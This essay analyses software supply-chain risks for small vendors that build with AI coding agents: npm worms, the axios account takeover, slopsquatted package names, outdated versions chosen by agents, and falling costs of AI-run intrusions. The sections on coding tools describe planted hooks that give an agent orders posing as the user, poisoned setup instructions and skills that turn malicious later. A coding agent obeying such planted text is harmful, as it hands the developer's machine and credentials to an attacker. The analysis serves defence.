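A small vendor also holds less data. *The Tragedy of Convenience* lists iHire, a recruitment site with about 3.45 million active members a month, among the services that fixed their flaws after a report. Anyone with a link from one of iHire's text messages could take over the recipient's account, and the codes in the links were so short that the researchers got into a stranger's account on the second guess. If each of the forty clinics has 2,000 patients, the booking system holds details of 80,000 people. About 43 booking firms of that size would have to make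 the same mistake to put as many people at risk as iHire did.

The argument is strongest for a hosted product whose programmer is competent and still in business. Such a firm could plausibly leave fewer than 31% of its known flaws open, because repair and delivery, two of the four steps, are easy for it. Finding flaws is harder, and flaws that nobody finds also count towards s. Every step is harder for custom-built programs that run on customers' own machines, and once the contractor has moved on, s for any newly discovered flaw is probably close to 100%.

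## Outside code and coding tools that small vendors depend on

Most of the code in the booking system belongs to other people, which makes its flaws harder to find and fix. If the calendar library has a flaw, the partners have to wait for its author to release a new version and then install it. But some attackers get in through new versions, because one stolen login can be enough to publish a malicious release under a trusted name. A vendor that installs updates immediately therefore risks installing a malicious one, but the longer it waits, the longer it keeps old flaws.

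### How a small program comes to hold hundreds of packages

A *package* is a bundle of code that its author publishes in a *registry*, a public catalogue. The largest JavaScript registry is npm, and Python's is PyPI. A program lists the packages it needs, and a tool called a package manager downloads them. The name npm also refers to a package manager. Another package manager, pnpm, downloads from the same registry.

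Each package has its own list of packages it needs. Suppose the booking system names ten packages, counting the tools that build and test it. If each of those needs five others, and each of those needs three more, the system holds 10 + 50 + 150 = 210 packages, less any overlap, and the programmer chose only ten of them. Most people who have the package flat-cache on their computers have probably never heard of it, yet it had almost 150 million downloads a week in August 2026, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). One reason for the downloads is that ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript code, uses it.

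These lists usually give a range of versions, such as "any 1.x release from 1.14 onwards", so that bug fixes arrive automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found most lists accept new releases this way, which also lets a malicious release spread quickly. Even if the programmer gives an exact version for each of her ten packages, the versions of the other 200 still depend on ranges that strangers wrote.

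A *lockfile* closes this gap. The package manager creates it on the first install to record the exact version of all 210 packages, and later installs use those versions. The lockfile doesn't protect the first install or requested updates. A market with many more new programs therefore has many more installs in which a package manager picks the newest version of everything.

### The Shai-Hulud worm and the axios compromise

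In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). On each infected machine, it searched for access keys to GitHub and the big cloud services, sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose machine it was on, added its code to that developer's other packages, and published new versions. The worm could spread without a flaw in any of those packages because it had the developer's login and users' package managers accepted the next release.

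*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces parts of the lead maintainer's account of how an attacker compromised axios, a package that programs use to send requests to web services. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and then to a video call. During the call, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. Installing the supposed update gave the attacker control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

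At 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, the attacker published a version of axios that installed a second package, which in turn installed a remote-control program. About 40 minutes later, the attacker did the same to an older line of axios, so that programs with version ranges on either line would install a malicious release. Users began reporting the problem at around 01:00, and the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. Another contributor noticed this at 01:38 and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, two hours and 54 minutes after the first one appeared.

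Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2026) of the monitoring company Datadog. That is about 1.7 million downloads in 174 minutes, though many would have been of older versions pinned by lockfiles. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the security firm Huntress saw the first infections after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. The total is unknown but must be higher, since Huntress sees only its own customers.

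A descendant of Shai-Hulud spread faster. On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library. The attacker published a malicious version at 09:35 UTC, and by 13:20 the worm, which Likhith calls ChainDrop, had reached 444 packages. The registry restored a clean version of keyv after about 100 minutes. The infected versions of two other packages, one in Deliveroo's namespace and one in Picsart's, were still the latest available more than seven hours after the worm published them.

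Download counts make ChainDrop look bigger than it probably was. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) counts installs of all versions of the affected packages. But the malicious release of keyv was 6.0.0, a new major version, so a program set to accept nothing later than version 5 would not have installed it. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm run in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories that matched its pattern for storing stolen data.

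The worm also infected packages from Deliveroo and the data company Qlik, neither of which is a small vendor. Large companies install the same packages as the booking firm, and probably many more, so the fourth premise, that small teams share fragile dependencies, is true but also applies to large companies. Small teams differ more in what happens after an infection. The programmer's laptop probably holds the key to a database with 80,000 patients' details. After the first worm, CISA advised replacing all developer credentials immediately, but ChainDrop installs a watcher that launches another attack when the owner cancels the stolen GitHub key, so Likhith advises removing the watcher first. A company with a security team might read that in time, while two partners following the older advice would trigger the attack.

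### Ten thousand vendors and a three-hour release

Suppose 10,000 small vendors use the same package, directly or several levels down, with ranges that accept its next release. An attacker publishes a malicious release, and the registry removes it three hours later. A vendor takes it only by doing a fresh install in those three hours, meaning one in which the package manager chooses versions anew. If a vendor does r fresh installs a day at random times, its chance of taking the release is

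1 − e^(−r × 3/24)

| Fresh installs per vendor | Infected with automatic updates | Infected with a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 40 | 0 |
| One a week | 180 | 0 |
| One a day | 1,200 | 0 |
| Ten a day | 7,100 | 0 |

The last column is zero because the release is removed almost a week before any of these vendors would accept it. A one-day wait would work just as well here, since the extra six days help only against releases that nobody spots on the first day. The wait protects only vendors that have it on, so if a fifth of them use it, the figure for daily installs falls only from about 1,200 to 940.

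The number of projects exposed to a malicious release depends heavily on the rate of fresh installs, which coding agents probably raise because they start projects and add packages all day. Lovable gets 100,000 or more new applications a day, so about 12,000 would be started during a malicious release that lasted as long as the axios one. At most that many would be at risk, because only some would need the package and the platform may choose the versions itself.

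The seven-day wait also delays security fixes. If the same package later has a serious flaw and its author publishes a fix, vendors with daily fresh installs get the fix within about a day, but all 10,000 vendors with the wait stay exposed for at least a week. A package manager may allow exceptions, as pnpm does for named packages, but somebody has to know that the release is urgent, and the partner who answers the phone at the booking firm doesn't.

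A wait depends less than it might seem on other people installing the release first and being harmed. Automated scanners flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes of publication, without relying on victims to notice.

### Versions that coding agents choose

A programmer adding a package may look up its latest version. An AI model can do the same, or it can recall a version from its training data, which is months or years old. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks that called for common packages without naming them, and ran each task three times. In runs where the agent added the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an out-of-date version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39% of the time.

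The averages combine very different results for package registries and GitHub Actions. On npm and PyPI, neither agent chose an old version, because both used install commands that fetch the newest one or wrote a range that allowed it. On GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically, every run used an outdated version. No install command exists there, so the agents typed a version label from memory, such as v4 when the latest was v7. Labels of this kind caused a third of the scanner findings in *SWE-chat*, so at least part of that study's count comes from a practice that the newest agents still follow.

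*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) checked 117,062 changes to package lists in popular GitHub projects for known vulnerabilities. When AI agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for humans. A patched version already existed in 87% of the agents' cases, and always choosing it would have cut their rate to about 0.3%. The agents' vulnerable choices are also harder to fix later, because 37% of them require moving to a new major version, which can break the program, against 13% for humans.

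The same study found that the agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerable packages than they removed, while the humans' changes removed 1,316 more than they introduced. This comparison is weaker because, as Singla and colleagues caution, the two groups may have had different tasks. The human pull requests in the sample changed almost ten packages each on average and the agents' fewer than two, so the human sample probably includes large clean-up updates that agents were not asked to do.

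Agents also install package versions with known vulnerabilities when a project specifies them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested agents on Python projects whose dependency lists pinned a package to a version with a published vulnerability. Across nine set-ups and ten packages, the agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. In a minority of runs, the agent mentioned the vulnerability but had still installed the package. A human programmer would probably do the same, since the list asks for that version, so the result is better evidence about pinning than about AI. Pinning protects a project from later malicious releases but also keeps it from getting later security fixes.

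Sharma and colleagues' remedy is a tool called YUL, which blocks every version except the newest and gives the agent the replacement to use. It corrected 93% of Opus's out-of-date choices and 96% of DeepSeek's. In 9 of the 30 GitHub Actions runs with DeepSeek, the model's reasoning included the possibility that YUL's message might be an attack. That suspicion is reasonable when text inside a tool's output directs the model to a version it has never seen.

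But insisting on the newest release rules out waiting. Between 00:21 and 03:15 on 31 March, a tool with this rule would have steered agents to the malicious axios release. A safer rule would be to use the newest release that is at least a few days old, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called *slopsquatting*, an attacker registers one of these invented names, fills the package with malware and waits for someone else to get the same recommendation. The usually quoted figure comes from a study of 2024 models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages recommended in that study did not exist, and that there were 205,474 invented names.

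The 19.7% figure is out of date for the leading models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Most of the drop is due to the kind of model tested. In the 2024 study, open-source models averaged 21.7% and commercial ones 5.2%, so good commercial models have hardly improved, while the one open-weight model in the new study has caught up with them.

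All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of four companies' models. Searching for invented names on this scale is cheap, at about $1,160. Yet only 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but only one name on it was registered.

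If models suggest the names that later get registered as often as other invented names, about 3 answers in 10,000 would name a package that a stranger registers within six months. This estimate is probably too low because Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it, which excludes names that attackers had already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

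Churilov's study used plain questions and answers, whereas an agent can try to install the packages it suggests. If no package has the name it invented, the install fails and the agent picks something else. If an attacker owns the name, the install succeeds and nothing looks wrong. The vibe coder doesn't see the invented name in either case.

### Coding tools as dependencies

The booking system also depends on the tools the partners use to build it. A coding agent can read their files and run commands, and it often has access to their passwords. They may add extensions, connectors that link the agent to services such as email or a database, and *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for particular jobs. None of this ships to the clinics, so a list of the product's components would leave it out. The Vercel attackers got in through a tool of this kind.

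In ChainDrop, the attacker targeted these tools by adding settings files to keyv's public code, one for Claude Code and one for the editor VS Code. Starting a Claude Code session in a copy of the project, or opening the copy in VS Code, ran the malware even if the developer installed no package. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from *hooks*, the commands that such a settings file can add, as coming from the user. A planted hook could therefore run a program and also give the agent orders that appear to come from the user.

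Skills have a problem that lockfiles solved for ordinary packages. Security researchers at SafeDep showed in January 2026 how a harmless skill can become malicious without changing. Its script installs a package without specifying an exact version. Reviewers find nothing wrong because the package is clean or doesn't exist yet, and the attacker publishes the harmful version later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no review at installation could catch this, and that specifying the version would prevent it with almost no effort from the skill's author. But users would depend on the author to do this, and the author may be the attacker.

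An agent will also act on what it reads. Bagmar and Saraf altered projects' set-up instructions to send agents to an untrusted registry or a misspelled package. Their own check, which blocks suspicious install commands before they run, caught 10 of 11 such scenarios. For the partner who cannot program, asking an agent to "get this project running" becomes risky, because it can hand control to whoever wrote the project's instructions.

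### Writing a function instead of importing it

AI can also reduce reliance on outside packages, because a programmer who once imported a package to format dates or pad a number can have a model write those twenty lines instead. Some evidence suggests that agents do this. Sharma and colleagues built each npm task around one of the registry's ten most-downloaded packages, and Opus added the package in only 9 of 30 runs. In the other 21, it met the request without declaring any package.

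In the invented example, removing one of the ten chosen packages removes up to 21 packages in total, along with up to 21 strangers' logins that an attacker could steal. The replacement code has flaws too. At the density that Deng and colleagues found, 600 lines of home-made helper functions would contain about a quarter of a vulnerability on average. But an attacker has to find that flaw in one small firm's program, whereas a hijacked package infects its users automatically. The firm may therefore gain a few flaws with a low p and lose some with a very high p.

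The drawback of copying a function instead of installing a package appears later, if the code turns out to have a flaw. Somebody may publish a CVE and a fix for a flawed package, and a scanner will then flag the package for the firm. No author will fix the copied function, and no scanner can match it by name to a known flaw. If a model wrote the same mistake for a thousand firms, none of them would learn that they share it.

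The choice between a package and home-made code should therefore depend on the job. Code that formats a phone number needs almost no upkeep, and the programmer can read it in a minute. But home-made password storage and encryption often fail in ways that only a specialist notices. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that counts home-made cryptography as a failure even if the program works. A vibe coder, who reads neither the package nor the function, is usually better off with a well-known package for anything to do with logins.

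It is also unclear whether AI-written programs have fewer packages overall. In the study by Singla and colleagues, 45% of the agents' changes were additions and 29.5% were removals. Asking for security can also increase the number of packages, as it did in Andročec's test.

### Package defences and who gets them by default

Lockfiles and waiting periods do the most for a vendor with no security staff, since neither needs anyone to judge a release. Santos-Grueiro (*A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36. The sample favours waiting periods, because attacks that are well documented publicly are often the ones caught quickly. pnpm's stated reason for its own waiting period is that registries usually remove malicious releases within an hour, although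 removal took almost three hours in the axios attack.

A waiting period does little against a package that is malicious from the start and stays unnoticed. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight such packages in a campaign that began in August 2023 and made the news in October 2026. Their 40,000 downloads over three years were a tiny fraction of axios's.

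Since version 11, from April 2026, pnpm has by default waited one day before installing a new release, but it accepts a release less than a day old if nothing older fits the request. Many older releases fit a request for "any 1.x version" of axios, so the wait would have worked there. If an agent asks for exactly the newest version, as YUL tells it to, nothing older fits and pnpm installs the new release. The wait is strict if the user sets it explicitly. npm added a waiting period in February 2026, but it is off by default, according to Stephane Robert's blog.

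The biggest recent change to a default affects install scripts, small programs that a package can run on the user's computer as soon as it arrives. Both the axios attack and ChainDrop's infected packages relied on them. Since version 12, released on 8 July 2026, npm has skipped these scripts unless the user allows them, as pnpm had done since January 2025. ChainDrop still spread through 444 packages four weeks after that release, probably partly because many people had not upgraded. Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that the npm team was still hoping to get version 12 into the supported releases of Node, which is how most people get npm.

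| Default setting | npm before version 12 | npm 12 | pnpm 11 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a lockfile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skips install scripts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waits before accepting a new release | No | No | One day, loosely |

Skipping install scripts stops only code that runs during installation. Malware elsewhere in the package still runs when the program starts. Some useful packages also need their scripts. One is bcrypt, which many programs use to protect passwords, so the booking firm may have to approve a script to build its login page. According to Gooding, the approval tool shows the script's command but not what it does. A vibe coder's agent would probably approve the script to get the page working.

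*Signed build records* prove which version of the source code produced a release, but they give limited protection. The malicious axios had none, so a tool that expected them could have raised an alarm. ChainDrop's first releases had valid records because the attacker used the maintainer's account to change the source code, which the project's own system then built. An optional pnpm setting refuses a release if its records are weaker than those of an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% of attacked npm packages had earlier records to compare, and that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the check by adding records. The setting also blocks legitimate releases. Among the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures came from one security fix that a maintainer published by hand.

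Registries run their own checks, which require no effort from the vendor. But Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four npm releases containing an already documented form of the worm got past npm's malware scanning that September. GitHub, which runs npm, is also restricting the access keys that let a program publish without a second login step, and it expects to end direct publishing with them around January 2027. That should make stolen keys less useful, though it wouldn't have stopped ChainDrop's first releases, which used no such key.

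After an attack, a list of components helps the firm check whether it installed the bad version. The programmer can search her lockfile for the component's name, and pnpm 11 added a command that writes a formal list (InfoQ, 2026). Nobody sends such a list to a clinic by default, and a clinic manager could do little with 210 unfamiliar names. The list is useful to the clinic mainly if the vendor closes and somebody else has to take over the program.

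For the partner who built the calendar page, the building platform chose the package manager, or his agent used whichever one was already on the computer. If that was a version of npm from before July 2026, the only protection in the table that he has is a lockfile, which he doesn't know about.

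## Whether many small, varied targets are harder to attack

The last term in the formula, p, is the chance that an attacker exploits a remaining vulnerability within the year. The fifth premise is that attackers can profit from small targets. The main reason to think they can't is that bespoke programs vary, so an attacker who works out how to break into one may learn nothing about the next.

### Schneier's case for variety

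Bruce Schneier's argument from April 2026, on his blog Schneier on Security, comes down to four steps.

1. Bespoke programs differ.
2. Outside attackers seldom have the code.
3. Many of these programs don't last long.
4. A flaw in a one-off program has only one victim to repay the cost of finding it.

The conclusion is that variety favours the defender, and it depends mostly on the fourth step. A one-off program is also easier to repair, because its owner can fix it without consulting anyone, while fixing a flaw in a popular product may need several companies to cooperate.

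Besides the programs that stay online for years or end up in shared libraries, Schneier sees two more limits. He expects AI to become good at finding flaws in a shipped copy of a program without the source code. That wouldn't affect the booking system, which runs on the firm's own server, but it could affect a program that a contractor installs on a clinic's computer. He also expects attackers to turn from software to people, by tricking staff or stealing their passwords, and a stolen password works as well on a unique program as on a common one.

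### One dominant system

People worried about the dangers of everyone running the same software long before AI wrote code. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and four colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002, so nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the machines they reached were so predictable.

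Geer and colleagues called this *cascade failure*. Spare computers don't protect against it if they have the same flaws, so they recommended using more than one kind of computer, as farmers grow more than one crop. The report's publisher, an industry association, had been warning about Microsoft's dominance since the antitrust case of the 1990s and had an interest in the conclusion.

The outage of 19 July 2024 is the best recent case for variety. CrowdStrike, which makes security software for companies, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines (quoted in Communications of the ACM). Yet Raghavan and Schneier (2024) report in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and that hospitals, banks and emergency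 call systems were also disrupted. The outage was an accident, but an attacker in control of CrowdStrike's updates could have reached the same computers. If those organisations had been spread evenly over ten different products, one bad update would have stopped about a tenth of them.

The argument that variety helps is strong for disasters and weaker for ordinary break-ins. Suppose 1,000 clinics each face a 5% chance of a break-in each year. If they all run the same program and one flaw opens every copy, all 1,000 are broken into in one year out of 20, on average, and none are in the other years. If each clinic runs a different program, about 50 are broken into every year. The average is 50 a year either way. Variety removes the year in which every clinic is hit, which matters a great deal to a health service that cannot work with every clinic down. It doesn't make any one clinic safer unless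 it also lowers the 5%.

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, had second thoughts seven years later. In *Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that computers running the same system are less alike than potatoes of the same variety, because they have different firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the 2003 report had played down the drawbacks of variety, since one system locked down by experts is safer than two systems run by people who know neither well. Two kinds of system are hardly better than one, because real protection would take hundreds of varieties.

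Bespoke software could supply the hundreds of varieties, but it makes the problem of expertise much worse. Nobody is an expert on the clinic's reminder program, and even the person who made the calendar page is not an expert on it.

Variety inside one organisation can also make it easier to attack. Schneier notes that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. If a clinic replaces one product with five home-made tools, and each tool has a 10% chance of letting an attacker in during a year, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

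### Short lives and hidden code

How much a short life helps depends on how fast attackers find new programs. Suppose an attacker comes across a flawed site after T days on average, at a random moment. A program that is online for t days then has this chance of an attacker finding it:

1 − e^(−t/T)

| Time online | Found, if attackers take 30 days on average | Found, if they take 3 days |
|---|---|---|
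| One day | 3% | 28% |
| One week | 21% | 90% |
| 30 days | 63% | over 99% |
| One year | over 99% | over 99% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that Schneier's third step is safe only if the software lasts about a day or attackers stay slow. A clinic that builds a reminder program presumably wants to use it for years. There don't seem to be any published figures on how long bespoke programs stay online. Deleting a program ends the risk only if the owner also deletes its data and access keys, and it would be easy to take down the page and forget the database.

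Hiding the code helps more, but mainly against flaws that take some study to find. Anyone who visits a web application can try things and see how it responds. The receptionist found the flaw in the calendar page this way, by accident. Real break-ins by AI models have also been simple. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

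Schneier expects AI to remove the obvious flaws first, leaving only subtle ones. If he is right, keeping code secret will then protect software more than it does now, because attackers need the code to find subtle flaws. That future is some way off, because the most common flaw in the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited was broken access control, which an outsider can often find by testing the application.

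### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Schneier's argument starts from the premise that bespoke programs differ. Variety protects them only if their mistakes differ too, and engineers tested a version of that assumption forty years ago.

In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. With three versions, two can outvote a faulty one. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

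The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, ten times as often, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together. Several programmers had made the same wrong assumption, for example that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Different people get the same parts of a problem wrong because those parts are harder.

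Variety still helped in the experiment. More than 90% of the tests that made any program fail made only one fail. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The study found only that separately written programs fail together more often than chance predicts, so calculations that assume independence overstate the benefit of variety.

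Knight and Leveson's students all solved the same problem, while bespoke programs such as a booking system and a lunch rota have little in common. But an attacker only needs both makers to have forgotten the same kind of check, even if the two programs don't fail on the same input.

AI has made it cheap to write a second or tenth version of a program, which makes the old idea of using several versions affordable again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. The benefit depends on AI models making independent mistakes, and on other tasks they don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models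 picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So a market in which the booking firm uses Claude and its competitor uses GPT is probably less varied than it looks.

Those were test questions, not programs, but the evidence on code is similar. The same unencrypted access token kept recurring in Deng and colleagues' replays, and Churilov's five models invented many of the same package names. In Veracode's autumn test, models usually failed to prevent cross-site scripting, so an attacker who tries it on AI-written forms has a good chance of succeeding whichever model wrote them.

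### One mistake on 170 sites

A *shared-cause vulnerability* is a flaw that appears in many programs because they share a component, a platform or the model that wrote them. A malicious package is the clearest example of one caused by a shared component. CVE-2025-48757 was caused by a shared platform, and probably by a shared model as well.

Many applications made with Lovable keep their data in a hosted database that the page in the visitor's browser queries directly. Anyone can see the key the page uses, which is safe as long as the database has rules about who may see which rows. If those rules are missing or too loose, a stranger can download the whole table. The application appears to work either way, because the page requests only the rows it is meant to show.

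Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival platform Replit, noticed the problem on one site in March 2025. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase and found 170 (10.3%) that exposed data to strangers. The data included names, email addresses and access keys for other services. Lovable disputes the CVE, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application.

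That may be a fair division of responsibility legally, but it makes no difference to an attacker. The 170 sites had different purposes, different pages and unrelated owners, so they were a varied population by Schneier's first step. But an attacker could use the same question on all of them without needing the source code, and the scan that found them was a small job for two people.

Symbiotic Security's 2026 scan found the problem on under 4% of sites, so it may have become rarer, but the two scans used different samples and methods.

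### When an attack pays

Variety lowers p only if it makes attacks less profitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that many people with poor security never come to harm because an attacker who works at scale has to make a profit on average. A trick that works only occasionally may therefore not be worth trying. Knowing a dog's name may sometimes get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts they opened would be worth.

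In its simplest form the rule is to attack when

p × V > C

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is what the attempt costs. (This p differs from the yearly chance in the formula, which rises when more attempts become worthwhile.) Suppose breaking into a clinic's reminder program would be worth $500 to a criminal and an attempt has an even chance of success. The expected return is 0.5 × $500 = $250. The attack loses money if somebody has to spend $2,000 of their time searching for a flaw, but it is profitable on average if an AI can do the search for $20.

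The same rule shows what sharing a flaw does. If a search costs F and the flaw it finds is present in n programs, each further attack costs only a small amount c, and the rule becomes

p × V > F/n + c

When n = 1, a $2,000 search costs far more than the $250 it returns. When n = 170, as on the Lovable sites, the same search costs about $12 a site. Variety protects the reminder program by keeping n at 1, but that protection ends when a shared platform raises n or AI lowers F.

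Small targets are also protected because attackers usually don't know which ones are worth anything, as Herley also wrote. If only one small program in 20 holds data worth $500, the average value is $25, the expected return is $12.50, and even the $20 search loses money. But suppose an AI can look at a site for $1 and tell whether it holds medical records or a lunch rota. Finding one worthwhile target then takes 20 looks, or $20, and searching it takes another $20, so the attacker spends $40 for an expected $250. Cheap sorting could therefore matter as much as cheap searching, and it should be easier for a model, since a site's purpose is usually clear from its home page.

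### The falling cost of a search

The best public evidence on how much effort a search for vulnerabilities takes came out on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the protected part of the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The first model to finish an AISI test of this kind did so in April, on a small and weakly defended network.

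GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. The table applies Herley's rule to these costs and the two invented ones, assuming a 50% chance of success.

| Cost of the attempt | Smallest target worth attacking |
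|---|---|
| $2,000 (invented) | $4,000 |
| $429 (GPT-6 Astra, median) | $858 |
| $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | $336 |
| $50 (GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run) | $100 |
| $20 (invented) | $40 |

By this estimate, the $500 reminder program is already worth attacking with the newer model, but not with the older one. The true cost of attacking a small application is probably well below $168, because finding a missing access check in a web page is much easier than taking over a defended company network.

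The table may make attacks look too easy. The prices cover only the use of the model, not the attacker's own time, the risk of arrest or the trouble of turning stolen records into money. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

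Most of those caveats matter less for the booking firm than for a bank, because nobody is watching the firm's network either. The caveat about safeguards matters, but perhaps not for long, because models with downloadable weights trail the leading ones by some months, and anybody who runs one can remove its safeguards.

The NCSC responded on the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its summary line is that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post at more length. The agency expects comparable capability to reach open models during 2027. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of basic government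 security standards. It also cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably get into any well-defended organisation today, and says defenders could probably detect such attacks. It asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. The booking firm could do that more easily than most, if one of the partners heard about the flaw in time.

So far the fall in cost has not shown up as a rise in attacks. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since an intelligence-agency warning in June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same in November. By then large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more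 than a thousand in a month. Even so, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

This is evidence against the fifth premise, so the report's invented table may be too pessimistic. Criminals may already have enough ways to break in but too few ways to make money from it, in which case an easier search changes little. They may also be slow to adopt new tools. Or attacks on small vendors may have already started without anyone noticing or counting them. The available data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but my guess is that slow adoption accounts for most of the gap.

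Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers currently have the advantage because defenders can't use AI as freely. Martin reports that Chismon opened his argument with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. If so, tiny vendors should be an exception. The booking firm has no change board or rival departments, so its programmer can use AI to look for vulnerabilities in her own code this afternoon, provided she thinks of it before an attacker does.

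### What a vendor's customers are worth

Variety protects a target by making it too small to be worth attacking, but a tiny vendor isn't always a small target, because V includes everything an attacker can reach through the vendor. Suppose a two-person vendor runs a booking system for 40 clinics, and each clinic's records are worth $500. The system holds $20,000 worth of records, and an even chance of success makes an attempt worth up to $10,000, so the $2,000 search by hand was profitable even before AI. The vendor is worth forty times as much to an attacker as a clinic that builds its own program, with roughly the same defences.

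An attacker may do more harm with the clinics' email accounts than with the records. If the booking system sends confirmations from each clinic's own account, the firm holds the credentials for all forty, and an attacker who steals them can email patients as their doctor.

Something very similar happened in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft, an American maker of sales software. Its product Drift puts a chat window on a company's website and sends the conversations to the company's customer database, which Salesforce often hosts. To do that, Drift held an access token for each customer's Salesforce account. Attackers stole the tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from those accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were exposed. They also found that the attackers searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys, which would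 have let them get into other systems.

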